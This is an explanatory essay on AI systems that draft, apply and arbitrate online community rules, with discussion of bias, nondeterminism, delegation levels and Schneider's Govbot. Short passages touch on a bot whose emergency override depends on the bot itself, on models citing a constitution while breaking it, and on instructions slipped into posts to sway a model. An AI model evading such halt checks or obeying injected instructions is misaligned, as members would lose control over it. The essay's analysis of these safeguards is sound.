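# Using AI to draft, amend and arbitrate a community's rules: bias, unpredictability and safeguards

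## Community rules and the AI systems that handle them

A community-run system is a group whose members, or volunteers they accept, make and enforce its rules. Internet forums, wikis, cooperatives and some organisations built on blockchains work this way. Some of these groups now give part of the work to a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text that produces text in response to written instructions. A language model can draft or propose changes to a rule, check whether a post follows it, or suggest an outcome for a dispute between two members. It can do any of these tasks unfairly or unpredictably, and the two faults need different remedies.

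### Communities that govern themselves

A subreddit is a forum on Reddit where volunteer moderators enforce the rules. Wikipedia is an encyclopedia that its readers can edit, and its English edition makes major decisions through discussions open to every user. A cooperative server is a social media site that its users run together. At Social.coop, founded in 2017, members pay the bills, set the policies and do the work. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group that votes on rules and funds controlled by programs on a blockchain, which is a ledger that many computers keep jointly. Votes are usually weighted by the number of tokens each member holds.

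Members' say in governance varies widely between these communities. For *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities*, Kiene, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 40 leaders of subreddits, fan wikis and small social media servers. They note that on subreddits, the founder and the moderators whom the founder appoints do most of the governing. On the servers they studied, the founders govern alone, which makes Social.coop an exception. In a DAO, power depends on how many tokens a person holds, and in 2022 one person gathered enough to take control of Build Finance DAO and empty its treasury. Most communities also lack final authority over their own affairs. Reddit, for example, sets platform-wide rules in addition to each subreddit's own, and its staff enforce them. So when a subreddit hands a task to an AI, the moderators usually give up power that the members may never have had.

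The example from here on is an invented forum with 5,000 members, eight volunteer moderators and 2,000 posts a month. One of its rules is "No self-promotion", and an assumed 4% of posts, or 80 a month, break it. If the moderators share the posts evenly, each reviews 250 a month, which is feasible for a hobby but enough work to make help attractive.

### Three levels of rule

The top level contains the rules on who decides and how the rules may change. The middle level contains rules of conduct, such as "No self-promotion". The lowest level contains the settings and code that carry out the other rules. These determine, for example, who has a delete button, which words a filter blocks and how a program counts votes.

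The distinction between the upper two levels follows *PolicyKit* (Zhang, Hugh and Bernstein, 2020), which presents software that lets a community write its governance as short programs. The paper separates a "platform" layer, for everyday actions such as posting a message, from a "constitution" layer, for actions that change how the community governs itself. For example, a rule that a moderator must approve each post belongs to the platform layer, while a rule that two-thirds of voters must approve any new policy belongs to the constitution layer. Constitutional rules also govern their own amendment. In one of the paper's examples, a member wants to add a quorum of ten voters to the rule that changes need a majority, and her proposal must win a majority under the old rule.

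Zhang and colleagues adapted this scheme from Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how offline communities manage shared resources. She found that in successful communities, the people affected by the rules can take part in changing them. Her framework also has three layers: operational, collective-choice and constitutional. However, her first two layers fall within the "platform" layer of Zhang and colleagues' scheme, and none of her layers corresponds to the software.

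In online communities, the software needs a level of its own because it often doesn't match what the members agreed. Zhang and colleagues point out that Wikipedia's software has built-in permissions but no built-in deliberation, so editors carry out their decision procedures by hand, with some help from bots they wrote. Social.coop expects its technical team to implement the members' decisions, but Schneider, a member, writes in *Constitutional agents for online governance* that the team sometimes does so very slowly or not at all.

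DAOs have the opposite problem, since their code takes effect exactly as written, including any mistakes. In 2016 an attacker used flaws in the code of The DAO, the organisation DAOs are named after, to drain about $50 million. Restoring the money required a change to Ethereum, the blockchain The DAO ran on.

Kiene and colleagues found that leaders adopt conduct rules partly to show what kind of community theirs is and to look legitimate to other communities. A rule can therefore matter to members even if hardly anyone breaks it. Rewording it so that a machine can apply it more easily may make it less useful for these purposes, and counting correct removals would not measure that loss.

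### Four jobs

Drafting means writing a new rule. Amending means changing an existing one, which is harder in one respect because the new wording has to fit the other rules and the decisions moderators have already made under the old wording. In both cases, the AI's output remains a proposal until members ratify it, meaning they make it binding, usually by a vote.

Applying a rule means ruling on whether a particular post or action breaks it. The invented forum needs 2,000 of these rulings a month. The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) describes Rules Hub, which Reddit built for this job. Arbitrating also ends in a ruling, but it involves two members who disagree and give their own versions of the facts. For example, one says that the other copied her guide, and he replies that they both worked from the same manual. Such disputes are rare compared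 with posts, but more is at stake in each. Outside online communities, the American Arbitration Association already has an AI arbitrator for commercial disputes.

Mistakes spread differently in the four jobs. Members can catch a bad draft before they vote on it. A mistaken removal affects only one post, but it takes effect at once unless a person checks it first. A careless phrase in a ratified rule is worse than either, because it can distort every later decision based on that rule.

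### Filters, smart contracts and language models

Communities automated rule enforcement long before language models. The simplest tool is the keyword filter. On the chat service Discord, the people who run a community can list words and phrases, and a program called AutoMod responds when a message contains one. AutoMod also accepts patterns, so one line can cover fifty variations of "free Nitro" (Nitro is Discord's paid subscription). A smart contract, the kind of program DAOs rely on, runs on a blockchain and carries out fixed terms once certain conditions hold. For example, it might release funds when a vote passes.

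Schneider calls such mechanisms deterministic because the same input always produces the same output. He contrasts them with the decisions of a judge or an emperor, which outsiders cannot predict with the same confidence. On a typical subreddit, he writes, the keyword filter is deterministic, but the moderators' policymaking and mediation between members are not. Communities therefore had uneven judgment before they used any AI, and a fair test of an AI compares it with the moderators it would help or replace.

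A filter's mistakes are at least easy to trace. Suppose the invented forum blocks the phrase "my shop". The filter will always catch a member reminiscing about "my shop teacher" and always miss one who advertises with "link in my profile". A moderator can find the line responsible and correct it, but nobody can list in advance all the ways people advertise themselves. IBTimes UK's *Reddit Unveils AI-Powered Moderation Tools To Help Enforce Rules* quotes Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, describing the site's own filter as "heavily dependent on brittle keyword matching".

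A language model can apply a rule without a list of banned phrases. The moderators write a prompt, the instructions and material for a task. Here it would contain the rule, the post and a request to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the post breaks the rule. The model can handle phrasings that no one foresaw, but the moderators lose the guarantee that the same post will get the same ruling, and they have no single line of code to correct when a ruling is wrong.

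### How a language model produces an answer

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. It then picks the next token at random, weighted by those probabilities, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains. The model adds that token to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

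A setting called temperature controls how far the draw favours the likeliest token. If token i has the score z_i and the temperature is T, then

probability of token i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Take a post in which a member links to her own free tutorial, and suppose that at T = 1 the model gives "yes, this breaks the rule" a probability of 60% and "no" 40%. Two separate runs will then disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). Lowering T to 0.5 raises "yes" to about 69%. As T approaches zero "yes" approaches certainty, and at zero the software simply takes the likeliest token. For a blatant advertisement, with "yes" at 99%, two runs disagree only about 2% of the time even at T = 1. The draw matters most for borderline posts, which are also the ones that members argue about.

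Most answers are longer than a single word, so chance has more opportunities to affect them. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), a philosophy paper, stresses that each token constrains the ones after it, so the same question can receive inconsistent answers on different occasions. For example, an answer that opens with "The link leads to the member's own site" will probably end in removing the post, while one that opens with "The tutorial is free" may well end in keeping it.

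### Why the same question gets different answers

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, the obvious cause of varying answers, but some variation can remain. *GYROval* (2026) quotes documentation from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, saying that even at zero "results will not be fully deterministic". The paper attributes this to how servers group many users' requests into batches. It also cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, which ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero on a large model and got 80 different answers. With software that removes the effect of batching, all 1,000 were identical. Exact repetition is therefore possible, but a forum that rents a model over the internet will not usually control the software needed for it.

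Some models ignore the temperature setting. According to the documentation of DeepSeek's reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, setting a temperature causes no error but has no effect. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) checked this by sending the model the same problem twice. Both final answers were correct and identical, but the intermediate steps differed. For a community, this would mean the same ruling with different reasons. That is a smaller defect than a reversed ruling, but it may still matter to a member who wants to know why her post was removed.

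*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) examined how the probabilities underlying a model's text shift from run to run across different chips and batch sizes. The shifts were negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8, so this source of variation, too, mainly affects borderline cases.

A prompt's wording is a separate cause of variation in a model's output. *LLMbench* (2026), a tool for comparing models' outputs, tests repetition and rewording separately. One mode sends an identical prompt up to twenty times, and another makes minor changes to the prompt. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured both effects at temperature zero. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs when the prompt was repeated exactly, and in 57% when the input was changed slightly. For Meta's llama3.1-8b, the figures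 were 9% and 27%. These models are small and now old, and the study counted different texts, many of which could contain the same verdict, so the percentages are little guide to how often a current model would reverse a ruling. They do show that consistent answers to an identical prompt don't guarantee consistent answers when it is reworded, which matters because members do not all write alike.

The third cause is that providers replace models with newer versions, which changes the probabilities. A post that was acceptable in March may be removed in April even though nobody at the forum has changed the rule or the prompt.

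### Bias and unpredictability

Drafts or rulings are biased if they systematically favour some members, views or styles in ways the community's rules do not justify. If the forum's members had voted to bar newcomers from posting links, an AI that removed more of the newcomers' links would not be biased, because it would be enforcing that rule. Drafts or rulings are unpredictable if they vary in ways that no relevant difference between the cases explains.

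An AI system can be biased without being unpredictable, and the reverse. Suppose that newcomers write half of the forum's 1,920 innocent posts in a month, and that the moderators test two AI systems on them. The first wrongly removes 48 posts, all by newcomers, and removes the same 48 when the moderators run it again. The second also removes about 48, split evenly on average between newcomers and established members, but a second run removes mostly different posts. The first system is biased and the second is unpredictable, but both wrongly remove about 2.5% of innocent posts, so a moderator who looked only at the error rate could not tell them apart. Members could, because under the first system newcomers lose one innocent post in twenty and established members lose none, while under the second anyone can lose a post and will probably succeed by submitting it again.

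Making rulings more consistent can also make more of them wrong. In the free-tutorial example, where "yes" is at 60%, suppose the forum's members consider such links perfectly acceptable. Out of 100 such posts, a temperature of one removes about 60, while a temperature of zero, if the setting works as intended, removes all 100. The rulings become perfectly consistent, but about 40 more of them are wrong. If "yes" had been at 40%, the same change would have saved every post. *GYROval* cites Miller, a writer on the statistics of AI testing, who holds that a lower temperature may reduce random variation only by "injecting bias into the estimator". In a true/false example, lowering the temperature from one to zero shifted the expected result from 2/3 to 3/4. Miller means statistical bias, where the average differs from the true value. It becomes bias against a group of members when that group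 writes most of the affected posts, as would happen here if newcomers were the ones sharing tutorials.

Sensitivity to wording can be a form of either unpredictability or bias. If rephrasing a post changes the ruling and the changes follow no pattern, the AI system is unpredictable. But if it mostly removes posts by people writing in a second language, it is biased, and a moderator who tested one post at a time would have trouble noticing.

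## Deciding how much authority to give an AI

Before a community gives an AI any work, it has to decide how binding the AI's output will be. The options form a ladder, from least authority to most:

1. The AI informs. It counts, searches or summarises, and people do the rest. On the example forum, it might list every post that moderators removed last year for self-promotion.
2. The AI proposes. It drafts a rule or suggests a ruling, and nothing happens until a person adopts it.
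3. The AI decides unless a person objects. Its ruling takes effect and stands if nobody challenges it.
4. The AI decides finally. Nobody in the community can reverse the ruling.

The biggest jump in authority is from proposing to deciding unless someone objects, because it changes what happens when nobody acts. If all eight moderators are away for a week, an AI that only proposes removals removes nothing, while an AI that decides unless someone objects removes every post it flags. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, called "optimistic governance", for DAOs that run physical infrastructure. AI agents make very small decisions and people oversee them, which is justified only while people keep checking those decisions.

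### Knowledge and judgment

One way to decide what belongs on which rung comes from the study of parliaments. Legal Theory Blog's *Zamboni on Artificial Intelligence in Legislative Governance* (2026) reproduces the abstract of an article by Mauro Zamboni, a legal scholar at Stockholm University. He separates the epistemic functions of lawmaking (gathering, analysing and communicating knowledge) from legislative judgment (choosing the law's direction, balancing competing interests, justifying the choice in public and taking responsibility for it). Zamboni thinks AI can greatly strengthen the epistemic functions, but that judgment should stay with the institutions that have authority to legislate.

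Suppose the forum is considering whether "No self-promotion" should allow links to free tutorials. The moderators can know how many tutorials they removed last year, but they need judgment to decide whether helping newcomers find readers is worth a more cluttered front page, because no count can settle that question.

Part of Zamboni's case rests on democratic authority, which founder-run communities such as subreddits usually lack. His point about responsibility applies better to them, since members can ask a moderator who chose badly to explain herself or step down. He also argues that legislation shapes the future while an AI's knowledge depends on the past. That argument seems weaker for a small forum, whose human moderators also learn from the past and whose members can describe new circumstances in a prompt.

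An AI that only informs members may also have to make judgments. If it condenses 300 comments on the tutorial question into one page, it has to pick which objections to include, and most members will vote on the basis of that page. Counts and searches are safer tasks for it, because a sceptical member can check them against the posts.

### Modular politics

Schneider has proposed two designs that would involve AI in much more of a community's affairs. Both are meant to counter what he calls "implicit feudalism", the concentration of power in whoever set up a group or runs its server. Ordinary community software does little to prevent this. Most of it has no juries, term limits or formal debates, as Schneider, De Filippi and colleagues pointed out in *Modular Politics* (2020).

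Under modular politics, fixed software holds the administrator's powers, such as appointing moderators and changing settings. Members decide how to use those powers by plugging in modules. To be able to vote out an administrator, they add a referendum module and connect it to the administrator's rights. When somebody calls a vote, the program opens the ballot, counts the votes at the deadline and transfers the rights, so nobody has to persuade a technical team to act. A module can still leave room for discretion, such as by giving moderation to a rotating group of members. But Schneider held that the underlying software must be deterministic and tolerate no margin for error, or power would gradually return to the people who know how to run servers.

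Versions of this exist. Cities use Decidim to consult their residents, and DAOs use Aragon. Schneider built his own, Modpol. University of Colorado Boulder's *Introducing Modpol, a Game Mod for Governance* (2022) describes it as a self-governance toolkit, first implemented in the multiplayer game Minetest.

Building Modpol taught him how hard the idea is to carry out, and few communities took it up. He came to appreciate the simplicity of having one person in charge. Decidim needs a government willing to give up power, which is rare. Members of DAOs on Aragon have gamed the rules, and he thinks clear rules encourage this, because someone will always find a way to obey the letter and defeat the purpose. Complicated modules also favour technical experts, whose power the design should limit.

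### Constitutional agents

By February 2026 Schneider was reluctantly arguing for putting an AI at the base instead, because of two developments. Anthropic had chosen to guide its Claude models with a readable essay of nearly 30,000 words rather than a long list of commands. Users of OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI agent operate a person's computer, were also showing that agents could run technical systems from plain-language instructions, although he mentions the "mayhem" that resulted.

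In a community with a constitutional agent, the founders write a constitution in ordinary language, perhaps from a template, and give it to a bot with administrator powers. The constitution can contain exact procedures, such as the vote needed to amend it, as well as reflections on the community's values. The bot works out how to apply the constitution using whatever features the platform has. A sentence describing a referendum should be enough for the bot to run one, so nobody needs to write a referendum module. The constitution could even tell the bot to hand all authority to one person.

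Schneider keeps two checks. A supermajority of members could override the bot, and a platform hosting many communities could impose its own constitution that limits theirs. The platform's constitution might, for example, forbid communities to abolish appeals. It would also give the platform's owner a say in how every community governs itself.

Schneider's *Govbot* (2026), published the same month, describes a prototype bot for Mastodon, the software that runs Social.coop, and for the workplace chat service Slack. When a member makes a request, the bot looks up the relevant passages of the constitution and its own record of past decisions, decides what to do, acts on the platform and logs its reasons. On Mastodon it has more than 35 powers, including suspending accounts and deleting posts. An early revision removed all the hard-coded governance logic, but Schneider kept fixed tools for arithmetic,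 dates and random selection.

Those tools guarantee a correct count, but the model still has to decide which threshold applies. In the sample constitution, Schneider's *Governance Constitution* (2026), that choice can determine the outcome. Suppose members vote 60 to 40 to override the bot's interpretation of a provision. One section lets members overturn an interpretation by an ordinary vote, so the override passes. Another provides for overriding an interpretation by constitutional amendment, which needs three times as many votes for as against, so the override fails. The bot should ask the community about any serious ambiguity, but it also judges which ambiguities are serious.

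The emergency check has a similar weakness. Two-thirds of voters can halt the bot or reverse its actions, but without hard-coded governance logic, enforcing that vote may depend on the bot itself. A small program outside the bot's control that counts the votes and cuts off its access would be more reliable, though it would bring back a piece of modular politics. As a last resort, the sample constitution relies on the server's administrator, who has "ultimate technical control". This is a sensible precaution, but it restores the administrator's power, which Schneider set out to limit.

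Schneider calls Govbot early-stage software. No one appears to have published results from using it in a live community, or a reply to his argument. For now, the case for constitutional agents depends on reasoning and on what researchers know about language models in general.

### Can a constitution offset a model's training?

Schneider used to distrust AI in governance because models carry biases from their training, which undermine any claim that they are neutral. Those biases matter more in a bot that runs the whole community than in one that summarises its discussions. He now argues that a "well-crafted constitution could compensate" for them, and much of his new position depends on that claim.

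Anthropic's example supports this less than it seems to. In the company's original method, a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, and developers then train a model on the revisions. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) stresses the difference between shaping a model's disposition in training and constraining its actions at run time. A forum gives the model its constitution in the prompt, after training has ended, so the constitution has to work against whatever tendencies the model already has.

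In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested how well a written principle can do that. They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflected opposing cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained copies of each of three models towards one side. At intervals, they told the copies to answer according to a written principle from one side or the other.

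At first, the models followed either principle well. With more training, they increasingly gave the trained side's answer even when prompted to give the opposite one, including on topics absent from the training. In most of these failures, the models could also no longer tell which answer matched the principle. A bot with this problem could cite the forum's constitution while breaking it. A little extra training in matching answers to principles raised one model's success from near zero to over 90% and left its default leaning mostly intact.

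Training can produce a strong leaning from a slight preference. In the standard mathematical account, if every answer on one side earns at least Δ more reward than every answer on the other, the best response to training multiplies the odds of the favoured side by at least

exp(βΔ)

where β measures how hard the training pushes. With βΔ = 3, a model that started out evenly divided ends up favouring one side by about 20 to 1.

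Dierking and colleagues trained their models on a single one-sided signal, which no company does, so we can infer little about commercial models from the size of the effect. The pattern is still a problem for Schneider. A constitution works well when a model's leanings are mild but worst when they are strong, which is when the community needs it most. Fixing this also requires retraining the model, which a forum that rents its model usually can't do.

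Evidence from other models is patchier. According to *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026), models often follow their trained habits as assistants when instructions conflict with those habits. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compared how far prompts shifted models' judgments in English, Romanian and Chinese. Gemma 3 27B's judgments shifted easily in all three, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted in some languages. A constitution that works with one model may therefore fail with its replacement, or for members who write in another language. A model that is easily swayed by prompts will also be swayed by someone who slips a persuasive instruction into a post.

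Even a model with no leaning has to interpret the text. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution and asked five open models whether responses in real conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the cases. Disagreement was among the highest on the rule that a response should "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". Telling the models how to read the rules, for instance narrowly or broadly, generally reduced disagreement on the five most contentious ones. These models are now old, but Schneider wants a constitution to include reflections on "spirit and values", which resemble the rules they disagreed on.

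A good constitution can offset some bias in some models, but nobody can tell from the document alone which biases it will offset or in which models. A forum could get a first indication by replacing a principle in the constitution with its opposite and having the model rule on the same posts again. If the rulings hardly change, the constitution has little influence on them.

### The QOC DAO and the last human approval

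Jansen and Verdot (2025), in *QOC DAO*, propose a path that ends with the AI deciding finally. QOC stands for question, options and criteria. The question is usually whether to fund a proposal, the options are yes and no, and the criteria might include community benefit and financial safety. Each criterion has a weight, and each option gets a mark out of 100 on each criterion. Then

score of an option = Σ_j (weight of criterion j × the option's mark on criterion j)

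and the option with the higher score wins. In the first step, members give the marks. In the second, AI agents simulate the groups with a stake in the proposal and give the marks, but members make the decision. In the third, the agents' result is the decision, without any human approval. The path skips the rung where the AI decides unless a person objects, which would have been a cheap way to learn how often members disagree with it.

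Jansen and Verdot say the last step enables "unbiased governance". It does remove the voters' personal interests from the final decision. But somebody still describes the groups and sets the weights, and whoever sets the weights can change the result even if the AI gives every mark perfectly. Suppose "yes" gets 80 for community benefit and 30 for financial safety, and "no" gets 40 and 70. If benefit carries 60% of the weight, "yes" wins by 60 to 52. If it carries 40%, "no" wins by 58 to 50.

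Their own test gives more reason for doubt. They ran 102 past proposals from an organisation called PowerDAO through the system with three OpenAI models and compared the results with the members' votes. They also scored each model's errors, treating the members' votes as correct and counting a wrong approval as ten times worse than a wrong rejection. The last two rows below are calculated from the same votes, for imaginary programs that never read a proposal.

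| Decision-maker | Approved | Agreement with members | Rejected against members' vote | Approved against members' vote | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerDAO members | 70 | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-4-mini | 76 | 67% | 14 | 20 | 214 |
| GPT-5-mini | 40 | 55% | 38 | 8 | 118 |
| GPT-5 | 27 | 52% | 46 | 3 | 76 |
| Approve everything | 102 | 69% | 0 | 32 | 320 |
| Reject everything | 0 | 31% | 70 | 0 | 70 |

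Approving everything would have matched the members more often than any of the models did. The two newer models also erred mostly in one direction. Of GPT-5's 49 disagreements, 46 went one way and 3 the other. If both directions had been equally likely, a split that lopsided would occur less than once in a billion tries.

The members may have approved weak proposals that GPT-5 was right to reject. But then the claim that the model is free from bias needs evidence that it followed the DAO's criteria more faithfully than the members did, and Jansen and Verdot offer none. They suggest that GPT-5's caution may be preferable where wrong approvals do serious harm, and they concede that weighting wrong approvals ten times as heavily as wrong rejections is subjective. Even with that weighting, rejecting every proposal scores better than using GPT-5. If both errors are weighted equally, GPT-4-mini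 does best of the three models.

In a study of KlimaDAO, an AI's recommendations matched about 97% of past decisions. Before relying on a figure like that, a community should check what share of proposals its members approve, because an AI that always recommended approval would match that same share of decisions.

### Criteria for delegating

*Resourced Authority* (2026) lists features that make an AI agent suitable for a community to govern, among them a definable membership, reversible effects and verifiable outcomes. It rates community content moderation as a medium fit, with verifiable outcomes missing. A community has to assess the fit for each kind of decision, and the designs above suggest five things to look at.

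Reversibility is the most important factor in deciding how much authority to give an AI. A moderator can restore a deleted post in seconds, but a change to the voting rules can make its own reversal harder. If an AI raised the threshold for changing rules from half to two-thirds, members would need two-thirds to lower it again, so a 60% majority could not undo the change.

Stakes and volume both matter, because the expected harm is the number of decisions times the error rate times the harm of one error. If an AI tags the forum's 2,000 monthly posts by topic and gets 5% wrong, 100 posts are misplaced and people are mildly irritated. Volume also determines whether people need to delegate the decision. If an AI flags all 80 offending posts and 48 innocent ones, each of the eight moderators has 16 posts to judge a month instead of 250, so they can make every removal themselves. With a hundred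 times as many posts and the same number of moderators, each would have 1,600 to judge, and letting the AI decide unless someone objects would start to look reasonable.

Some of an AI's errors are easier to notice than others. Everyone sees an advertisement that it lets through, but only the author is sure to notice a wrongful removal, and an author who is new may assume that she broke the rule. Hardly anyone notices a slanted summary. If an AI's decisions stand unless someone objects, they are in practice final when nobody notices the error.

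The last consideration is whether members can leave. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026) argues that being able to take one's data to another AI provider turns the other promises of good governance into rights. This applies only partly to communities, because a member who has written tutorials on a forum for ten years may be able to copy them elsewhere but can't take her readers. Leaving also doesn't help much against a biased model if the next forum uses the same one.

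The table applies these criteria to five decisions on the example forum. The volumes for suspensions and rule changes are assumptions.

| Decision | Reversible? | Stakes | Volume | Are errors visible? | Does leaving protect members? | Highest sensible rung |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging a post by topic | Yes, at once | Very low | 2,000 a month | Yes, to author and readers | Hardly needed | Decides unless a person objects |
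| Removing a post for self-promotion | Mostly, but the discussion may have moved on | Moderate | About 80 a month | Mainly to the author | Partly | Proposes |
| Suspending a member for a year | Only in part | High | Three a month | Mainly to the member | No, she is already out | Informs |
| Rewording "No self-promotion" | Yes, by another vote | High, since it affects every later ruling | Two a year | Often only after months of rulings | Partly | Proposes |
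| Changing the voting threshold | Sometimes only under the new threshold | Very high | Once in several years | Often only at the next close vote | Poorly, and those who leave lose their vote | Informs |

None of the five reaches the highest level of authority. Even for tags, letting an author correct a mistake takes the moderators almost no effort, so the forum would gain nothing by making the AI's choice final.

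Delegation also has a downside for the people who used to do the work. Researchers at the Mendoza School of Business found that rule-enforcing bots on Reddit diminished the role of human moderators. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) warns that members who stop applying their rules lose the expertise they need to improve them. This is a reason to give an AI authority for a fixed period and require a vote to renew it, while some members still know how to do the job.

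## Drafting a new rule

A draft rule takes effect only once members ratify it, but most members see only the finished text and can only vote yes or no. Whoever writes the draft therefore decides much of the outcome before the vote. Drafting a rule with AI has six steps: stating the problem, collecting members' views, writing several drafts, checking them, disclosing what the AI did, and ratifying the final text.

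### Stating the problem

The committee that writes tax law in the US House of Representatives used to decide what a bill should do before anyone wrote the text. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) describes how Ward Hussey, the House's main tax drafter for much of the postwar period, questioned staff about their policy choices, the consequences and the alternatives before writing the legal language. In the mid-1990s the committee began to require the text first. A congressional office can now type an idea into a chatbot and get a bill without anyone asking Hussey's questions.

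A forum can return to the older order with little effort. Before asking the AI for any wording, the moderators write down what has gone wrong, with a dozen real posts as examples. The AI can then do part of Hussey's job, if they tell it to ask questions instead of writing a rule. It might ask whether a link to a free tutorial counts as promotion, or whether a member may mention her shop when somebody asks where to buy a part. TaxProf Blog suggests that this kind of exchange could recover some of the expertise Congress has lost, but reports no trial of it.

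An AI is less helpful for checking whether the moderators have identified the right problem. In McQue's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, Monique Priestley, a Vermont legislator who regularly uses language models, worries that chatbots tend to validate their users' opinions. She adds that legislators are often building a case for something they already want to pass. If a moderator types "Newcomers keep spamming us, so write a rule", the AI will probably write a rule about newcomers, even if established members posted half of last year's advertisements. The moderators would catch this by first counting how many of the removed posts came from each group.

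### Collecting members' views

The UK government built a tool called Consult to sort responses to public consultations. Consult looks for common themes in the answers to each question, officials edit the list of themes, and a language model assigns each answer to one or more of them. The Independent Water Commission (2025), which reviewed water regulation in England and Wales, used it on a call for evidence that drew over 50,000 responses. According to the government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, the sorting took about two hours and cost £240, and experts needed 22 hours to check the results.

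In another evaluation of Consult, reviewers took a median of 19 seconds per answer. At that pace, the experts could have checked about 4,200 answers in 22 hours, which is only a sample. Four campaigns by outside organisations produced 48,345 of the 50,114 responses. The other 1,769 came through the Commission's own website, by email or by post, and policy experts themselves read the long submissions from regulators and water companies.

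The government's accuracy claim is also weaker than it looks. Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of experts 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. But Consult had two groups it could match, while each group had only one. Incubator for AI's *Insights*, a page from the government team that built the tool, gives a fairer figure, which is that reviewers left between 64% and 69% of Consult's answers unchanged. That is still higher than 55%, but the reviewers saw Consult's answers before giving their own, and people tend to accept what a machine suggests. The Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute used a better design to test a similar tool, comparing analysts who could see the AI's answers with analysts who could not.

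Most of Consult's errors are omissions. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports that 125 people who reviewed its work on a disability benefits consultation added 19,047 themes it had missed and removed 6,498 it had wrongly assigned. About 4.5% of answers made a point that no theme on the list covered. The corrections moved the common themes by only half a place in the ranking on average.

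A list of themes is probably good enough for a ministry that wants to know the public's main concerns. But a forum drafting a rule also needs the individual comments that such a list leaves out. If one member points out that the new rule would ban the repair guides she hosts for disabled users, her comment may improve the draft more than fifty comments like "I hate spam" would.

A forum also has much less to read. If 200 members comment and each comment takes a minute to read, eight moderators can split the work and finish in 25 minutes. When a UK department used the software behind Consult on 800 responses, staff found the main themes faster but still had to read every response to write their report. The forum's moderators should therefore read every comment first, then use the AI to look for objections they overlooked.

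Machine-written submissions are a threat at any size. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, warns that plausible generated comments could drown out genuine ones. The article quotes Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin, who says that an AI tool for objecting to British planning applications already exists. Organised campaigns are older than language models, but they used to be easy to recognise. The Independent Water Commission could separate out one of the four campaigns it received because all 970 responses followed the same template, but a language model can word each response differently.

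Suppose 60 of the 200 forum comments, or 30%, ask for free tutorials to be exempt from the rule. One enthusiast then registers 100 accounts and has a language model write a different plea for each. Now 160 of 300 comments, or 53%, favour the exemption.

Schmitz's remedy is to let every citizen say one thing. That works for a government that can identify its citizens, but a forum can identify only accounts. It could accept comments only from accounts created before the consultation, but this would exclude the newest members along with the fake accounts, and a rule on self-promotion may affect those members most. Trying to detect AI text is worse, because honest members also use AI to write, especially in a second language. It is safer to use the consultation to collect reasons, where repeating an argument adds no weight, and to measure support in a vote with its own rules on who may take part.

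### Finding wording that a group accepts

Once the moderators know what members think, they need a text that most members can accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, ran the largest experiments on using AI for this and published them in *Science* as *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They called their system the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

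*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) describes a system that used language models to draft statements for a small group. Each member first wrote a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model then wrote 16 possible group statements, and a second predicted from each person's opinion how that person would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings by a voting method that compares candidates in pairs, and kept the winner. It did this four times, and the participants ranked the four winners themselves. They then criticised the statement that came first, the system wrote revised versions, and they voted again. Each question took about 15 minutes.

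The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. The preference was modest, at just over 56%, where 50% would mean no preference. The AI took seconds to produce a statement, while the mediators took several minutes. Groups were also less divided afterwards.

When the researchers removed parts of the system to see which mattered, they found that the simulated election contributed most. That is encouraging for a forum, which can ask any language model for several drafts and have real members rank them.

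*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to the size of each side, while the statements revised after criticism gave the minority more than its share. The researchers counted people as majority or minority according to whether they first agreed or disagreed with the proposition. The original team reproduced its main findings in a sample representative of the UK population. This makes it less likely that the findings depend on who took part, but it is not an independent replication.

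Whether extra weight for a minority is a fault depends on what the community wants and has promised its members. If 10 of 40 commenters object to a rule because they would lose their only way of finding readers, the other 30 might gladly give them more than a quarter of the say. But if the forum's rules promise everyone an equal voice, that extra weight is a bias. Tessler and colleagues point out that designers can adjust the voting method to amplify minorities on purpose. In a community, the members should control that setting. The researchers' definition of a minority can also miss people. Newcomers to the forum might be spread across both sides of the first question and still share an interest that neither side mentions.

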